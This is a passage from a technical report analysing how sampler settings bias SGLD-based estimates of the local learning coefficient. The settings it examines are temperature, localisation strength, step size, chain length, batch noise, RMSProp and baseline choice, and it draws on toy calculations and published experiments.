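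Lau and colleagues themselves depart from β = 1/log n in their language-model experiment. They trained a transformer with about 3.4 million weights on batches of 100 texts, then sampled with β = 1/log(100). If 100 also replaces n, then nβ is about 22. Training used 5 million texts, and using that number for n in both places would make nβ about 324,000, or about 15,000 times larger.

The remaining approach is to tune nβ by hand. Chen and Murfet explain that researchers moved away from 1/log n because the sampler behaves better at other temperatures. They report using nβ = 10 and γ = 300 for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights. Cullen and colleagues chose nβ = 30 and γ = 5. The next table gives the curvature cut-offs for these and some other published settings.

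| Experiment | nβ | γ | Cut-off γ/nβ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, larger deep linear networks | 72,382 | 1 | 0.000014 |
| Lau and colleagues, ResNet18 | 4,621 | 1 | 0.00022 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, particle network | 1,385 | 1 | 0.00072 |
| Hitchcock and colleagues, lattice network | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Cullen and colleagues, modular addition | 30 | 5 | 0.17 |
| Chen and Murfet, Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |

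The largest and smallest cut-offs differ by a factor of about two million. The losses and weights have different units, so a larger number in the last column doesn't always mean a coarser measurement. But the best evidence that the estimator recovers λ comes from the deep linear networks in the top row, and it doesn't show that an estimate with a cut-off of 30 would be close to λ.

Cullen and colleagues keep the sampler settings fixed, interpret absolute LLC values only "up to an estimator-dependent scale", and test whether the estimates follow a predicted pattern. For a network with K hidden units, their theory predicts λ = ½K(3p − 1) under some conditions, and their estimates do grow linearly with both p and K. However, in the quadratic formula each direction has its own factor, nβh/(nβh + γ), so two networks share a common scale only if their curvatures are distributed alike. If doubling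 K doubles the number of directions at every level of curvature, the estimate also doubles, preserving the linear growth in K. If wider networks also have sharper or flatter directions, the slope against K reflects changes in both λ and curvature.

### What does Watanabe's theorem promise?

Chen and Murfet justify other temperatures by noting that Watanabe's theorem covers β = β₀/log n for constants β₀ other than 1. Multiplying the loss by c multiplies β₀ by c, so the theorem gives the same limit for the original and scaled losses as n grows. This agrees with λ not depending on c.

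The theorem gives little guidance for any single experiment. With one dataset, every temperature corresponds to some β₀, so the theorem rules none of them out, and it doesn't give the estimate's distance from its limit. It also doesn't cover the practice of keeping nβ at 30 for datasets of every size, because it requires a constant β₀, and this practice makes β₀ fall from 0.0035 at 100,000 examples to 0.0004 at a million. If nβ stays fixed, the samples never move closer to the minimum as the dataset grows.

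Even with β = 1/log n, the estimate converges slowly as n grows. Lau and colleagues expand the average of n times the sampled loss into terms that include λ·log n, a random fluctuation U_n·√(λ·log n/2), and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Here λ is the coefficient that they conjecture equals the LLC, and U_n is a random quantity whose typical size doesn't grow with n. After division by log n, the fluctuation in the estimate is U_n·√(λ/(2·log n)). For λ = 100 and 50,000 examples, this is about 2.1·U_n, which is tolerable, but halving it would require four times the log n, or about 6×10¹⁸ examples.

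The remainder may be a bigger problem because, although it is bounded in n, it can be very large for a network with many weights. In the quadratic case, the spring makes the estimate too low by ½ Σ γ/(nβh_i + γ). This error goes to zero as nβ increases, but a million directions with curvatures at the cut-off, h_i = γ/(nβ), would make it 250,000.

### Is temperature dependence an error, a resolution or a spectrum?

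Researchers disagree about what it means when an estimate changes with temperature. On the most traditional view, the aim is to estimate λ, which doesn't depend on temperature, so any dependence in the estimate is an error. The remedy is to raise nβ or lower γ until the estimate stops changing. This would work in the two-direction example, but it may not work in real networks. Ji and colleagues found no such plateau in Pythia-1B. Both changes can also cause problems. Raising nβ requires smaller sampling steps, and Lau and colleagues note that lowering γ can let the sampler move into regions with lower loss than the starting point, which can make the estimate negative.

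Chen and Murfet instead treat temperature as a choice of resolution. They break the distribution of text into modes, which are patterns linking contexts to what follows them. In one mode they extracted from a large text corpus, contexts such as "in response" and "in order" predict "to". Each mode has a strength, which for the simplest word pairs is the square root of the pair's probability. Discarding the weak modes leaves a simplified distribution. They claim that an LLC estimate mostly reflects the loss on this simplified distribution, and that a sampler at a lower temperature picks up weaker modes.

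They prove part of this. Imagine two SGLD chains with the same noise, one using data from the full distribution and the other using data from the simplified one. The theorem assumes that replacing one distribution with the other changes the gradient by less than A and the average loss by less than B, everywhere the sampler goes. It also assumes that the loss has slope at most Q and curvature at most M. Leaving out small error terms, with a constant step size and enough data the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by less than

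nβ·Q·A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2nβ·B

This bound grows with nβ, so A and B must shrink to keep it fixed as the temperature falls. Shrinking them means discarding fewer modes, so the temperature sets the resolution.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Chen and Murfet support the limits A and B with plausibility arguments and acknowledge that the proof may need large batches, whereas SGLD normally uses small ones. The theorem also requires M to be less than γ/nβ, so that the spring pulls the two chains together faster than the loss can push them apart. For their Pythia-6.9B settings, this means M < 30. They found no measurements of curvature for large transformers, but cite an estimate of 150 for the largest curvature of a ResNet with 270,000 weights. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which they consider feasible. They say the condition would be unrealistic if the true curvature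 were orders of magnitude higher.

The quantity γ/nβ is also the curvature cut-off, so the theorem applies only when every direction is below the cut-off. In a quadratic basin, each direction then contributes less than ¼, so the estimates the theorem covers are less than half of λ. This is consistent with the idea that practical estimates measure something other than λ, but it makes it hard to use the theorem to support reading them as learning coefficients. The theorem limits how much weak modes can affect an estimate, but it doesn't show that a colder sampler will detect them.

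One proposal from an online forum is to measure the whole curve of estimates against temperature. It describes a network as a collection of circuits, which are parts that each do some job. A circuit is more efficient if it lowers the loss more for the precision it requires in the weights. Raising the temperature should destroy the least efficient circuits first. If so, a plot of the estimate against the logarithm of temperature would have flat stretches separated by jumps, and the length of each stretch would show how much the circuits at one level of efficiency improve the loss.

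But a plain quadratic basin can produce the same kind of plot. As nβ rises with γ fixed, the contribution of a direction with curvature h rises from 0 to ½, passing ¼ when nβ = γ/h. It takes an 81-fold increase in nβ for the contribution to rise from 10% to 90% of its maximum. Well-separated clusters of curvatures therefore produce steps even without circuits, while a broad spread of curvatures produces a smooth slope.

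Some temperature dependence comes from the loss itself. For example, the one-weight loss 0.01w² + w⁴, with no spring, has λ = ½ because the w² term dominates very close to the minimum. Further away, the w⁴ term dominates and the basin looks like one with λ = ¼. The estimate is therefore 0.26 at nβ = 30, 0.37 at 10,000 and 0.49 at a million. As an estimate of λ, 0.26 is an error, but it could be the right answer for someone who wants to know how the basin looks at the height the sampler reaches.

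In a quadratic basin, multiplying nβ and γ by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged. If the estimate does change, either the loss isn't quadratic at the height the sampler reaches or the sampler hasn't settled. A sweep over nβ alone also changes the ratio of nβ to γ, so it can't separate the effect of that ratio from the effect of the loss's shape.

The factor c matters under all three views. If temperature is a resolution, two losses at the same nβ but in different units have different resolutions. If the curve is a spectrum, multiplying the loss by 10 shifts the curve by a factor of 10 along the nβ axis. A hidden factor can even change the kind of distribution being sampled. With 50,000 examples and nβ = 4,621, switching from a mean over 1,023 tokens to a sum raises β from 0.09 to about 95 in the old units, well into the range that statisticians call a cold posterior.

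### The units of the weights

The spring adds another dependence on units because it penalises the squared distance between w and w*. Its effect therefore depends on how the network stores its weights, whereas λ doesn't. Lau and colleagues stress that their proof that λ is independent of the choice of coordinates works only in the limit. At any fixed tolerance, the volume of low-loss weights changes when the coordinates change.

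In the two-direction example, suppose someone stores the second weight in units ten times larger, so its numerical value is ten times smaller. The same change in the loss now happens over a tenth of the numerical distance, so the curvature in that direction rises from 0.1 to 10 and the estimate rises from 0.39 to 0.75.

Changes in weight size during training can have a similar effect. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel the overall scale of their input. If all the weights that produce that input double, the network still computes the same function, but the curvature in those directions falls to a quarter. With γ and nβ fixed, the estimate can then fall while λ stays the same.

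The ReLU rescaling test mentioned earlier seems to show that the estimate is safe from this problem. Furman and Lau divided the weights and biases of one layer by α and multiplied the weights of the next layer by α, and the estimate stayed the same for every α they tried. Their hand-set preconditioner gave each layer its own step size, because the rescaled landscape would otherwise have forced extremely small steps. They say that in real applications a program would have to learn these step sizes. (The entries they print seem to be the wrong way round for the rescaling they describe, so anyone repeating the test should check them.)

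A preconditioner of this kind changes how fast the sampler explores each direction, but it doesn't change the sampler's target distribution, so it doesn't correct the spring. Moving the second layer's original weights by some distance moves the stored weights α times as far, which makes the spring α² times as stiff for that layer. For the first layer, the spring becomes α² times weaker. At α = 10,000 and γ = 1, the spring strength in the original units would be 100 million for the second layer and one hundred-millionth for the first. The second layer could then hardly move, and the estimate should fall.

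Furman and Lau saw no such fall. They don't give the γ they used in this test, but the result suggests that the spring was extremely weak or absent. The experiment is good evidence that the loss part of the estimator respects the symmetry when the step sizes match the weights. It gives no reason to expect the same at γ = 100 or 300, where the spring can determine which directions affect the estimate.

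## How do step size and chain length change an estimate?

The formulas in the previous section assume exact samples from the localised posterior. Real SGLD runs take finite steps, stop after a limited number of them, and use noisy gradients from small batches. Each of these shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on the loss scale, so the errors change with the loss even when ε and T stay fixed. The derivations and worked examples in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

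### Steps that are too large

Take one quadratic direction with curvature h, and let k = nβh + γ be the combined stiffness of the loss and the spring. If u is the distance from w* in this direction, one step of SGLD gives

u(t+1) = (1 − εk/2)·u(t) + noise with variance ε

Once the chain settles, the variance v of u stays the same from step to step, so v = (1 − εk/2)²·v + ε. Solving for v gives

v = 1 / ( k·(1 − εk/4) )

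The localised posterior has variance 1/k, so the direction's contribution to the estimate is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εk/4). The excess is 2.6% at εk = 0.1 and 33% at εk = 1. At εk = 4, the drift moves the chain from u to −u, which is no closer to w*, and the noise makes the variance grow without limit.

Multiplying the loss by c multiplies the nβh part of k by c. The table uses the earlier model with curvatures 10 and 0.1 and a true λ of 1, sampled at nβ = 30 and γ = 100.

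| Loss multiplied by | Perfect sampling | SGLD with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 2.27 |
| 13 | 0.63 | No stable value |

The error in the third row is the easiest to miss, because the chain is stable and its losses level off even though the estimate is almost four times what perfect sampling would give. Cutting ε to 0.0001 lowers the estimate to 0.64.

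### Chains that are too short

A run starts at w*, where u = 0. Each step adds noise with variance ε, and the pull back towards w* is weak at first, so after t steps the variance is about εt. This holds while εkt is well below 1. The average excess loss in the direction is then ½hεt. Averaging over a whole run of T steps replaces t with T/2, and multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

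λ̂ ≈ ¼ · nβ · ε · T · trace(H)

where trace(H) is the sum of the curvatures. Discarding the first 90% of the run nearly doubles this, because the remaining steps have an average t of 0.95T. The localisation strength γ has dropped out, and the estimate is proportional to nβ, ε, T and the loss scale. It also measures the wrong thing. One direction with curvature 100 and a hundred directions with curvature 1 have the same trace, but their learning coefficients are ½ and 50.

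In most runs some directions have settled and others haven't. For small steps, a direction contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) · ( 1 − exp(−ε(nβh + γ)t) )

at step t. To contribute nearly ½, its curvature must be well above both γ/nβ and 1/(nβεT). The larger of these is therefore the curvature cut-off, to within an order of magnitude. Stopping after T steps has roughly the same effect as a spring of strength 1/(εT).

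The next table applies this to four experiments by Lau and colleagues, all of which used plain SGLD. It assumes β = 1/log n for the digit classifier, and n = 100 with one step per recorded sample for the language model.

| Experiment | γ | 1/(εT) | Cut-off from spring | Cut-off from chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest deep linear networks | 1 | 1,000 | 0.000014 | 0.014 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | 1,667 | 0.00022 | 0.36 |
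| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 100 | 250 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| Small language model | 100 | 5 | 4.6 | 0.23 |

In the first two rows, the spring has almost no effect, and the cut-off is at least a thousand times higher than γ/nβ suggests. During the ResNet18 run, a weight that doesn't affect the loss would move only about 0.024, whereas the spring would let it move about 1. Changing γ from 1 to 10 there would therefore hardly change the estimate. Someone could easily mistake this for evidence that the result is robust. In the language model, however, the spring sets the cut-off.

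Curvature also has an upper limit. If we ignore the spring, a direction is stable only if h is below 4/(nβε), which is 4T times the chain-length cut-off. Changing ε, nβ or the loss scale moves both limits by the same factor, and only a longer chain widens the range between them. For the ResNet18 run, the range is 0.36 to about 4,300. With the same settings, summing a loss over 1,023 tokens instead of averaging it would lower both limits by a factor of about a thousand.

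Lau and colleagues warn that the sampled losses should become truly flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate. Such a slope can be very hard to see. Suppose a network has 1,000 directions in every tenfold range of curvature, extending far below the cut-off. Making the chain ten times longer then adds about 500 to the estimate, but the last tenth of any run adds only about 23. If the estimate is 2,000, adding 23 raises it by about 1%, which the noise in the batch losses could hide.

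A better test is to repeat the run with a much larger T. Common practice doesn't require this. Hitchcock and colleagues tried combinations of ε, nβ and γ on several checkpoints, and increased the number of steps and the batch size only when they found no combination that worked.

### Noise from small batches

SGLD already contains deliberate noise with variance ε per step. The random choice of batch adds more. If the gradient for one weight has variance C across examples, the average over m examples has variance C/m. The update multiplies it by (ε/2)·nβ, so batch noise adds variance ε²(nβ)²C/(4m). Relative to the deliberate noise, this is

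ε·(nβ)²·C / (4m)

The samples spread out as if the injected noise were larger by this fraction, which raises the estimate. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies C by 100, so this error grows with the square of the loss scale, whereas εk grows at most linearly.

For a negative log-likelihood at the true distribution, C equals the curvature h by a standard identity. The batch-noise error is then nβ/m times the step-size error εnβh/4. This ratio would be about 2.3 in the ResNet18 run and about 145 with the settings for the largest deep linear networks (nβ = 72,382 and m = 500). A curvature of 6.4 would then be enough to inflate a direction's contribution by a third, whereas step size alone would require a curvature of about 690.

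Most of this did not affect those deep linear networks because their training outputs contained no noise. At w* the network fits every example exactly, so every example's gradient is zero, and so is C. The comparison with a more exact sampler on a small ReLU network also used noiseless outputs. Both tests are therefore weak evidence about language modelling, where the next token is unpredictable and gradients differ between examples even at the best possible weights.

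### Giving each weight its own step size

A single step size ε must be small enough for the sharpest direction, so the chain moves slowly along flatter ones. A preconditioner avoids this by giving each direction its own step size, but even if those step sizes are fixed, the target distribution stays the same only if the noise is scaled to match. Furman and Lau multiply both the drift and the noise variance by the same matrix. The corresponding formula in Lau and colleagues leaves the noise variance at ε, which would change the sampled distribution.

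The usual choice now is RMSProp, a method from neural-network training that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives pseudocode for it. For each weight, the program keeps a running average v of the squared batch gradient and uses the step size ε/(√v + a), where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The program computes v from the gradient of the loss before multiplying that gradient by nβ.

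This breaks the exact equivalence between loss scale and temperature. Multiplying the loss by c increases v and shortens the steps, but multiplying nβ by c has no direct effect on v. The table shows the consequences when batch noise makes up most of the gradient, √v is much larger than a, and nβh is much larger than γ.

| Quantity | Plain SGLD, loss or nβ × c | RMSProp, loss × c | RMSProp, nβ × c |
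|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off from spring | Divided by c | Divided by c | Divided by c |
| Step-size error, εk/4 | × c | Same | × c |
| Estimate from a very short chain | × c | Same | × c |
| Relative batch noise | × c² | × c | × c² |

RMSProp therefore removes only two of the ways the units of a loss affect an estimate. It protects less when batch noise is small, because a larger loss also keeps the samples closer to w*. Typical gradients then grow only as √c, and the step-size error still grows as √c.

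The protection also fails when gradients are small. Once √v is well below a, the method is plain SGLD with step size ε/a. Hitchcock and colleagues set a to 0.001 for their particle network, so a weight gets an adaptive step only if its gradients exceed about 0.001 in the units of that loss. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode, v also starts at 1 for every weight. With a decay rate of 0.99, v would take about 1,400 steps, most of a 2,000-step run, to fall to the level of a typical gradient of 0.001.

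Step sizes that depend on recent gradients create another problem because they vary with the chain's position w. In the limit of small steps, a chain with step size ε(w) samples from a density proportional to exp(−U(w))/ε(w) instead of exp(−U(w)), unless the update includes a correction term. The pseudocode has no such term. The chain takes shorter steps where the gradient is large, so it spends more time there, which raises the average loss. In the extreme case of one quadratic direction, no batch noise and a step size inversely proportional to the size of the current gradient, the estimate doubles. Setting the step size from a slowly changing average instead reduces the effect. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (2025) studies this problem for Bayesian neural networks.

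### Tests on networks with a known λ

The only large tests of accuracy use deep linear networks. Lau and colleagues report results for 545 networks in six size classes, with 2 to 40 hidden layers and widths from 5 to 3,000. They gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced at random. Chains started from weights found by ordinary training had similar accuracy to chains started from the true weights.

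The experiment's inputs ranged from −10 to 10, and their average square was about 33. In a deep linear network with independent inputs like these, the curvature in every direction is proportional to the average squared input. Standardising the inputs to an average square of 1 would have made every direction about 33 times flatter without changing λ, so more directions could have fallen below the cut-off at the same settings.

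Hitchcock and Hoogland built a stricter benchmark by constructing minima whose own λ is known exactly, rather than comparing each estimate with the smallest coefficient among the global minima. "Special" minima are the most degenerate, and Aoyagi's formula gives their λ. "Generic" minima are usually less degenerate, and finding their λ requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which limits the use of generic minima to networks with about 10,000 weights.

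| Class | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| Special, 100,000 weights | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| Special, 1 million | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| Special, 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| Special, 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

Estimating λ at special minima tests more than curvature. For a ten-layer network of width 1,000 whose overall matrix has rank 250, Aoyagi's formula gives λ ≈ 373,000. Curved directions contribute half their number, or about 219,000. The remaining 41% of λ comes from directions with zero curvature, where the loss rises only through higher powers of the weights.

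They used 100 learning problems, a million examples, batches of 500, γ = 1, β = 1/log n and one chain of 50,000 steps, of which they discarded the first 90%. They compared five samplers over a range of step sizes:

- SGLD, the plain version.
- RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD.
- AdamSGLD, which also averages the gradient itself over recent steps.
- SGHMC, which adds momentum and friction.
- SGNHT, which adds momentum and adjusts the friction as it runs.

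Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at that step size. RMSProp and Adam were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest at 10 million weights, smaller at 100 million and uncertain at 100,000.

RMSProp's advantage fits the stability calculation. In a direction that has settled, samples lie about 1/√(nβh) from w*, so the typical gradient is about √(h/nβ). RMSProp divides the step size by this gradient, so ε·nβ·h grows as √h instead of h. A chain of T = 50,000 steps can then cover curvatures that differ by a factor of up to about 16T², or 4×10¹⁰, compared with 4T, or 200,000, for plain SGLD. This assumes that the curved directions line up with individual weights, so the real gain is probably smaller.

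Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp to Adam partly because its failures are easier to notice. Above a certain step size, RMSProp's losses spike and its estimates rise far above d/2, the largest possible λ for a network with d weights. Adam gets worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its losses.

They also measured how often a sampler puts two networks in the right order. RMSProp and Adam did well over a wider range of step sizes, and they ranked networks well at smaller steps than they needed for good absolute values. This supports using the estimates for comparisons, but the networks differed greatly in size. A very short chain estimates a multiple of trace(H), which, like λ, tends to be larger in larger networks, so it could rank these networks correctly without estimating λ well. The same sampler may not correctly order two checkpoints of one network, or one network under two losses.

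In these small networks, the two momentum methods did best overall. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic minima but consistently too low at special ones, which would be expected if the zero-curvature directions had not settled. RMSProp and Adam gave estimates that were systematically too high at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation. The missing correction term would raise the estimates, but nobody has shown that it is the cause. A sampler's error can therefore depend on the kind of degeneracy at w*, and changing the loss can change that degeneracy.

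Three features of the benchmark make it easier than practical use. First, Hitchcock and Hoogland could choose the best step size for the generic–special comparison because they knew the answers. Second, λ in a deep linear network always equals half the difference in dimension between the weight space and the set of minima, so losses like w⁴, where λ is ¼ but this rule would give ½, never occur. Third, the label noise was probably small. Their estimator subtracts the loss on the first batch, which adds a random error of about 3,200 times the standard deviation of the loss across examples. In the generic class λ is at most 1,250, so noisy labels would have made this error larger than λ itself.

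In a test closer to practice, they estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer transformer over training. RMSProp gave consistent curves across step sizes, but plain SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, RMSProp returned errors, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate numbers. They ran both samplers at the same four values of ε, from 0.0001 to 0.003, but the same ε doesn't produce the same actual step. For a weight with a typical gradient of 0.01, RMSProp's step is up to 100 times larger. The test shows that RMSProp is easier to tune, but without a known λ it can't show that RMSProp's curve is correct.

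*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) calibrates its sampler on a deep linear network by selecting settings that reproduce the known λ. It then uses this procedure to guide influence measurements on the same network and data. It also finds that RMSProp works better than plain SGLD and is insensitive to the decay rate and to *a* within a certain range. This calibration is sensible when λ is known, but the settings would carry over to another loss only if that loss had its important curvatures in the same range.

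### Why no theorem guarantees the result

SGLD's accuracy on these networks is surprising, given the theory. Hitchcock and Hoogland collect several negative results about the version of SGLD that uses exact gradients. Roberts and Tweedie showed in 1996 that it fails to converge for a class of polynomial losses with degenerate minima. Hutzenthaler and colleagues showed in 2011 that it diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers its gradient grows too fast. The usual convergence proofs for SGLD don't apply because they assume slower growth.

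The loss w⁴ is an example where a sampler can diverge in theory but still work in practice. Ignoring the noise and the spring, one step changes w to w·(1 − 2ε·nβ·w²). This moves w further from zero if |w| exceeds 1/√(ε·nβ). With the ResNet18 settings, this threshold is about 33, while a typical sample from the posterior is about 0.07 from zero. A chain that ran forever would eventually cross the threshold, but one of 3,000 steps practically never will. A larger loss scale lowers the threshold.

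Theory gives no guarantee for the region that a finite chain explores. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, what determines this region is a central open question.

### The acceptance rate as a warning light

Older samplers correct step-size errors by sometimes rejecting a step. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) calculates an acceptance probability from the probabilities of the old and new positions and of moving between them in each direction, then accepts the step with that probability. Large numerical errors lower the acceptance probability. Lau and colleagues calculate it during SGLD but don't reject any steps. They recommend choosing the step size ε so that the acceptance probability averages between 0.9 and 0.95, and checking it only about once every twenty steps to save time.

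Their advice to increase ε when acceptance is too low and decrease it when acceptance is high seems backwards, since smaller steps reduce numerical error. Their acceptance formula also assumes noise with variance 2ε, so a user has to halve the SGLD step size before putting it in.

For their deep linear networks, Lau and colleagues plotted the average acceptance rate of every run. Rates varied widely among networks of similar size with the same settings, with a tail of low values, and some chains diverged. They conclude that the right step size depends on local geometry as well as model size, and that low acceptance may indicate a poor estimate. In the ResNet18 experiments, they kept the settings fixed and removed negative and divergent results by hand, though these were rare. If one step size suits some networks and not others under the same loss, there is little reason to expect it to suit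 two different losses.

However, the acceptance rate is an imperfect guide to the error in λ̂, because the same rate can correspond to different errors in networks of different sizes. Suppose D directions have the same stiffness k. For large D, acceptance is about 0.9 when D·(εk)³ is about 1. At that acceptance rate, εk is 0.1 with 1,000 directions, and the estimate is 2.6% too high. With a million directions, εk is 0.01 and the error is 0.25%. If εk were 0.1 with a million directions, acceptance in a settled run would average about 0.55, far below the recommended range, but the estimate would still be only 2.6% too high.

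High acceptance also does not show that a chain is long enough. As ε goes to zero, acceptance approaches 100%, but the chain hardly moves and the estimate approaches zero. Checking for this requires varying T or measuring how far the chain has travelled, as Ji and colleagues did in Pythia-1B.

### When longer chains make the estimate worse

Lau and colleagues say that extra steps waste time but don't reduce accuracy, which is true if the chain stays in the basin around w*. For chains that wander to places with lower loss, they suggest a smaller step size or a shorter chain as alternatives to a stronger spring, but either change can leave the basin underexplored.

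A chain can also move to a place with the same loss but a different λ. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) studies the continuous-time process behind SGLD for a non-negative analytic loss, starting from a point where the loss is zero. As the inverse temperature grows, the process can move only along the set of zero-loss points. Larsson divides this set into regions by λ and m, and finds that the process is strongly biased towards the more singular regions, where λ is smaller or, at equal λ, m is larger.

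The loss x⁴y² is zero on both axes. At any point of the x-axis except the origin, λ = ½, because the loss rises as y². On the y-axis, λ = ¼. The valley around the x-axis gets wider towards the origin, so random motion carries the process inward more often than outward. Larsson's heuristic calculation gives an average drift of −2/x in the paper's units of time, whose size grows without limit near the origin. The process reaches the y-axis, gets trapped there and continues along it.

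The theorem proves less than this picture suggests. It shows that the Dirichlet forms, which encode how a random process moves, converge to forms describing motion within each region. It doesn't prove that the process itself converges, and it doesn't join the motions in different regions into one path. It also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks. The theorem still holds with a fixed quadratic penalty such as the spring, which only adds a steady pull along the zero-loss set, so a fixed γ doesn't remove the attraction as nβ grows.

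How much this matters depends on εT. Suppose a chain starts at x = 1, y = 0 in the same example. Without the spring, it takes about 1/ε steps on average to reach the y-axis, or five million at the ResNet18 step size. A run of 3,000 steps at those settings would stay near its start and give an estimate of about 0.50, the correct local value. Perfect sampling from the localised posterior with the same nβ and γ would give about 0.24, because most of the probability lies near the other axis. In this case, a longer chain would sample the posterior more accurately but give a worse estimate of λ at w*.

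## What happens when the network is not at a minimum of the loss?

The mean-loss estimator subtracts the loss at w* because the theory assumes w* is the lowest point nearby. If the loss slopes at w*, the sampler drifts downhill, and the estimate includes the resulting drop in loss. The calculations and toy examples in this section are this report's own unless the text names a source.

### Why the loss usually slopes

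When a network is trained on one loss, a different loss need not be flat at the trained weights. The one-weight model from earlier, which fits events with probabilities 0.01 and 0.5, has its lowest Brier score at w = 0.105 and its lowest cross-entropy at about w = 0.035. Suppose we train it on the Brier score and then estimate its LLC using cross-entropy, with nβ = 1,000 and a very weak spring. The samples gather around 0.035, where the cross-entropy is about 0.012 lower than at the trained weight, so the estimate is about −12, even though λ for a one-weight model must lie between 0 and ½.

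Smaller changes to the loss have the same effect. If training reaches a minimum w* of L(w) + α|w|², L alone has a slope of −2αw* there. Lau and colleagues trained some of their ResNet18 networks with a penalty of this kind and left it out of the loss they sampled. A checkpoint from the middle of training has a slope even under its own training loss, because training is still making progress.

### A loss that only slopes

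The extreme case is a loss with no curvature at all:

L(w* + u) = L(w*) + g·u

where u is the displacement from w* and g is the slope. This loss has no minimum, so λ is undefined, but the sampler still returns a number. The localised posterior is proportional to exp(−nβ·g·u − (γ/2)|u|²), which is a normal distribution centred at −(nβ/γ)·g with variance 1/γ in every direction. The average loss is therefore nβ|g|²/γ below the loss at w*, and multiplying by nβ gives

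λ̂ = −(nβ)²·|g|²/γ

An alternative estimator, explained below, multiplies the variance of the sampled loss by (nβ)². The variance here is |g|²/γ, so that estimator returns the same magnitude with a positive sign. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives both results.

With nβ = 30, γ = 100 and a slope of length 1, the estimates are −9 and +9. They grow with the square of the loss scale, so multiplying the loss by 10 changes them to −900 and +900. By contrast, a curved direction at a minimum never contributes more than ½, however large the loss. Adding a million unused weights to the model doesn't change the estimates, so they don't measure degeneracy.

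A shorter chain gives a smaller error because it has less time to drift. After t small steps, the mean-loss estimate is about −½·ε·(nβ)²·|g|²·t. With the ResNet18 settings, a slope g of length 0.1 along flat directions would lower the estimate by about 61.

### Slope and curvature together

Most directions have some of both. For a direction with slope g and curvature h, and with k = nβh + γ as before, perfect sampling gives

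mean-loss estimate = ½·nβh/k − (nβg)²·(½nβh + γ)/k²

variance estimate = ½·(nβh/k)² + (nβg)²·γ²/k³

The table uses nβ = 30 and γ = 100.

| Curvature | Mean-loss, no slope | Variance, no slope | Mean-loss, slope 1 | Variance, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.375 | 0.28 | −1.03 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.0004 | −8.60 | 8.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −9 | 9 |

The variance estimate is much more accurate in the first row. The minimum is only 0.1 from w* in that direction, and the samples are centred three-quarters of the way there, where the loss is nearly flat. Raising nβ brings them closer to the minimum, so the slope's effect on the variance fades. The mean-loss estimate still subtracts the higher loss at w*, so its error eventually grows in proportion to nβ. Both estimates are badly wrong in nearly flat directions.

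A stiffer spring doesn't separate slope from curvature. When γ is far above nβh in every direction, the slope contributes −(nβ)²|g|²/γ and the curvature contributes ½·nβ·trace(H)/γ. Doubling γ halves both, so the mean-loss estimate is negative whenever 2nβ|g|² exceeds trace(H), however large γ is. This matters because *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another version of the transformer study described earlier, replies that estimates look stable throughout training if the spring is strong enough.

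### Where negative estimates come from

A mean-loss estimate is negative when the average sampled loss is below the baseline loss that the formula subtracts. Besides the wandering chains described earlier, Lau and colleagues name a second cause, which is that w* may not be near a local minimum. A baseline computed on a single batch can also be too high by chance. Ji and colleagues found that negative estimates were not rare in Pythia-1B under standard settings.

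Deleting negative estimates, as Lau and colleagues did for ResNet18, removes only the cases where the problem is obvious. If the curvature contributes 300 and the slope contributes −100, the estimate is 200, which looks ordinary. Two losses with identical curvature at w* but different slopes could then give two plausible positive estimates, and a reader couldn't tell from the estimates that the slopes caused the difference.

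### Which baseline should the formula subtract?

One response is to subtract a baseline other than the loss at w*. Cai compares three baselines on five small image classifiers trained on MNIST handwritten digits from different starting weights. The baselines are the loss at the checkpoint, the lowest loss recorded during the sampling run, and the lowest loss recorded during the run from the final checkpoint. The table gives averages over the five networks, with nβ = 10,000.

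| Epoch | Training loss | Checkpoint baseline | Lowest on path | Final-run baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

The same sampled losses give a rising curve with the checkpoint baseline and falling curves with the other two, so the choice of baseline determines whether the networks seem to have become less or more degenerate during training.

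The baseline for the final-run curve works out at about 0.0446, so at every epoch the curve equals the checkpoint curve plus 10,000 × (training loss − 0.0446). Much of its fall therefore comes only from the drop in training loss.

The lowest loss on the path tends to be too low as a baseline because it is the minimum of many noisy measurements. At nβ = 10,000, a baseline that is too low by 0.001 adds 10 to the estimate. With this baseline, the estimate also measures how far the samples rise above the lowest point they visited, and that point may be well above the true minimum.

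### An estimator without a baseline

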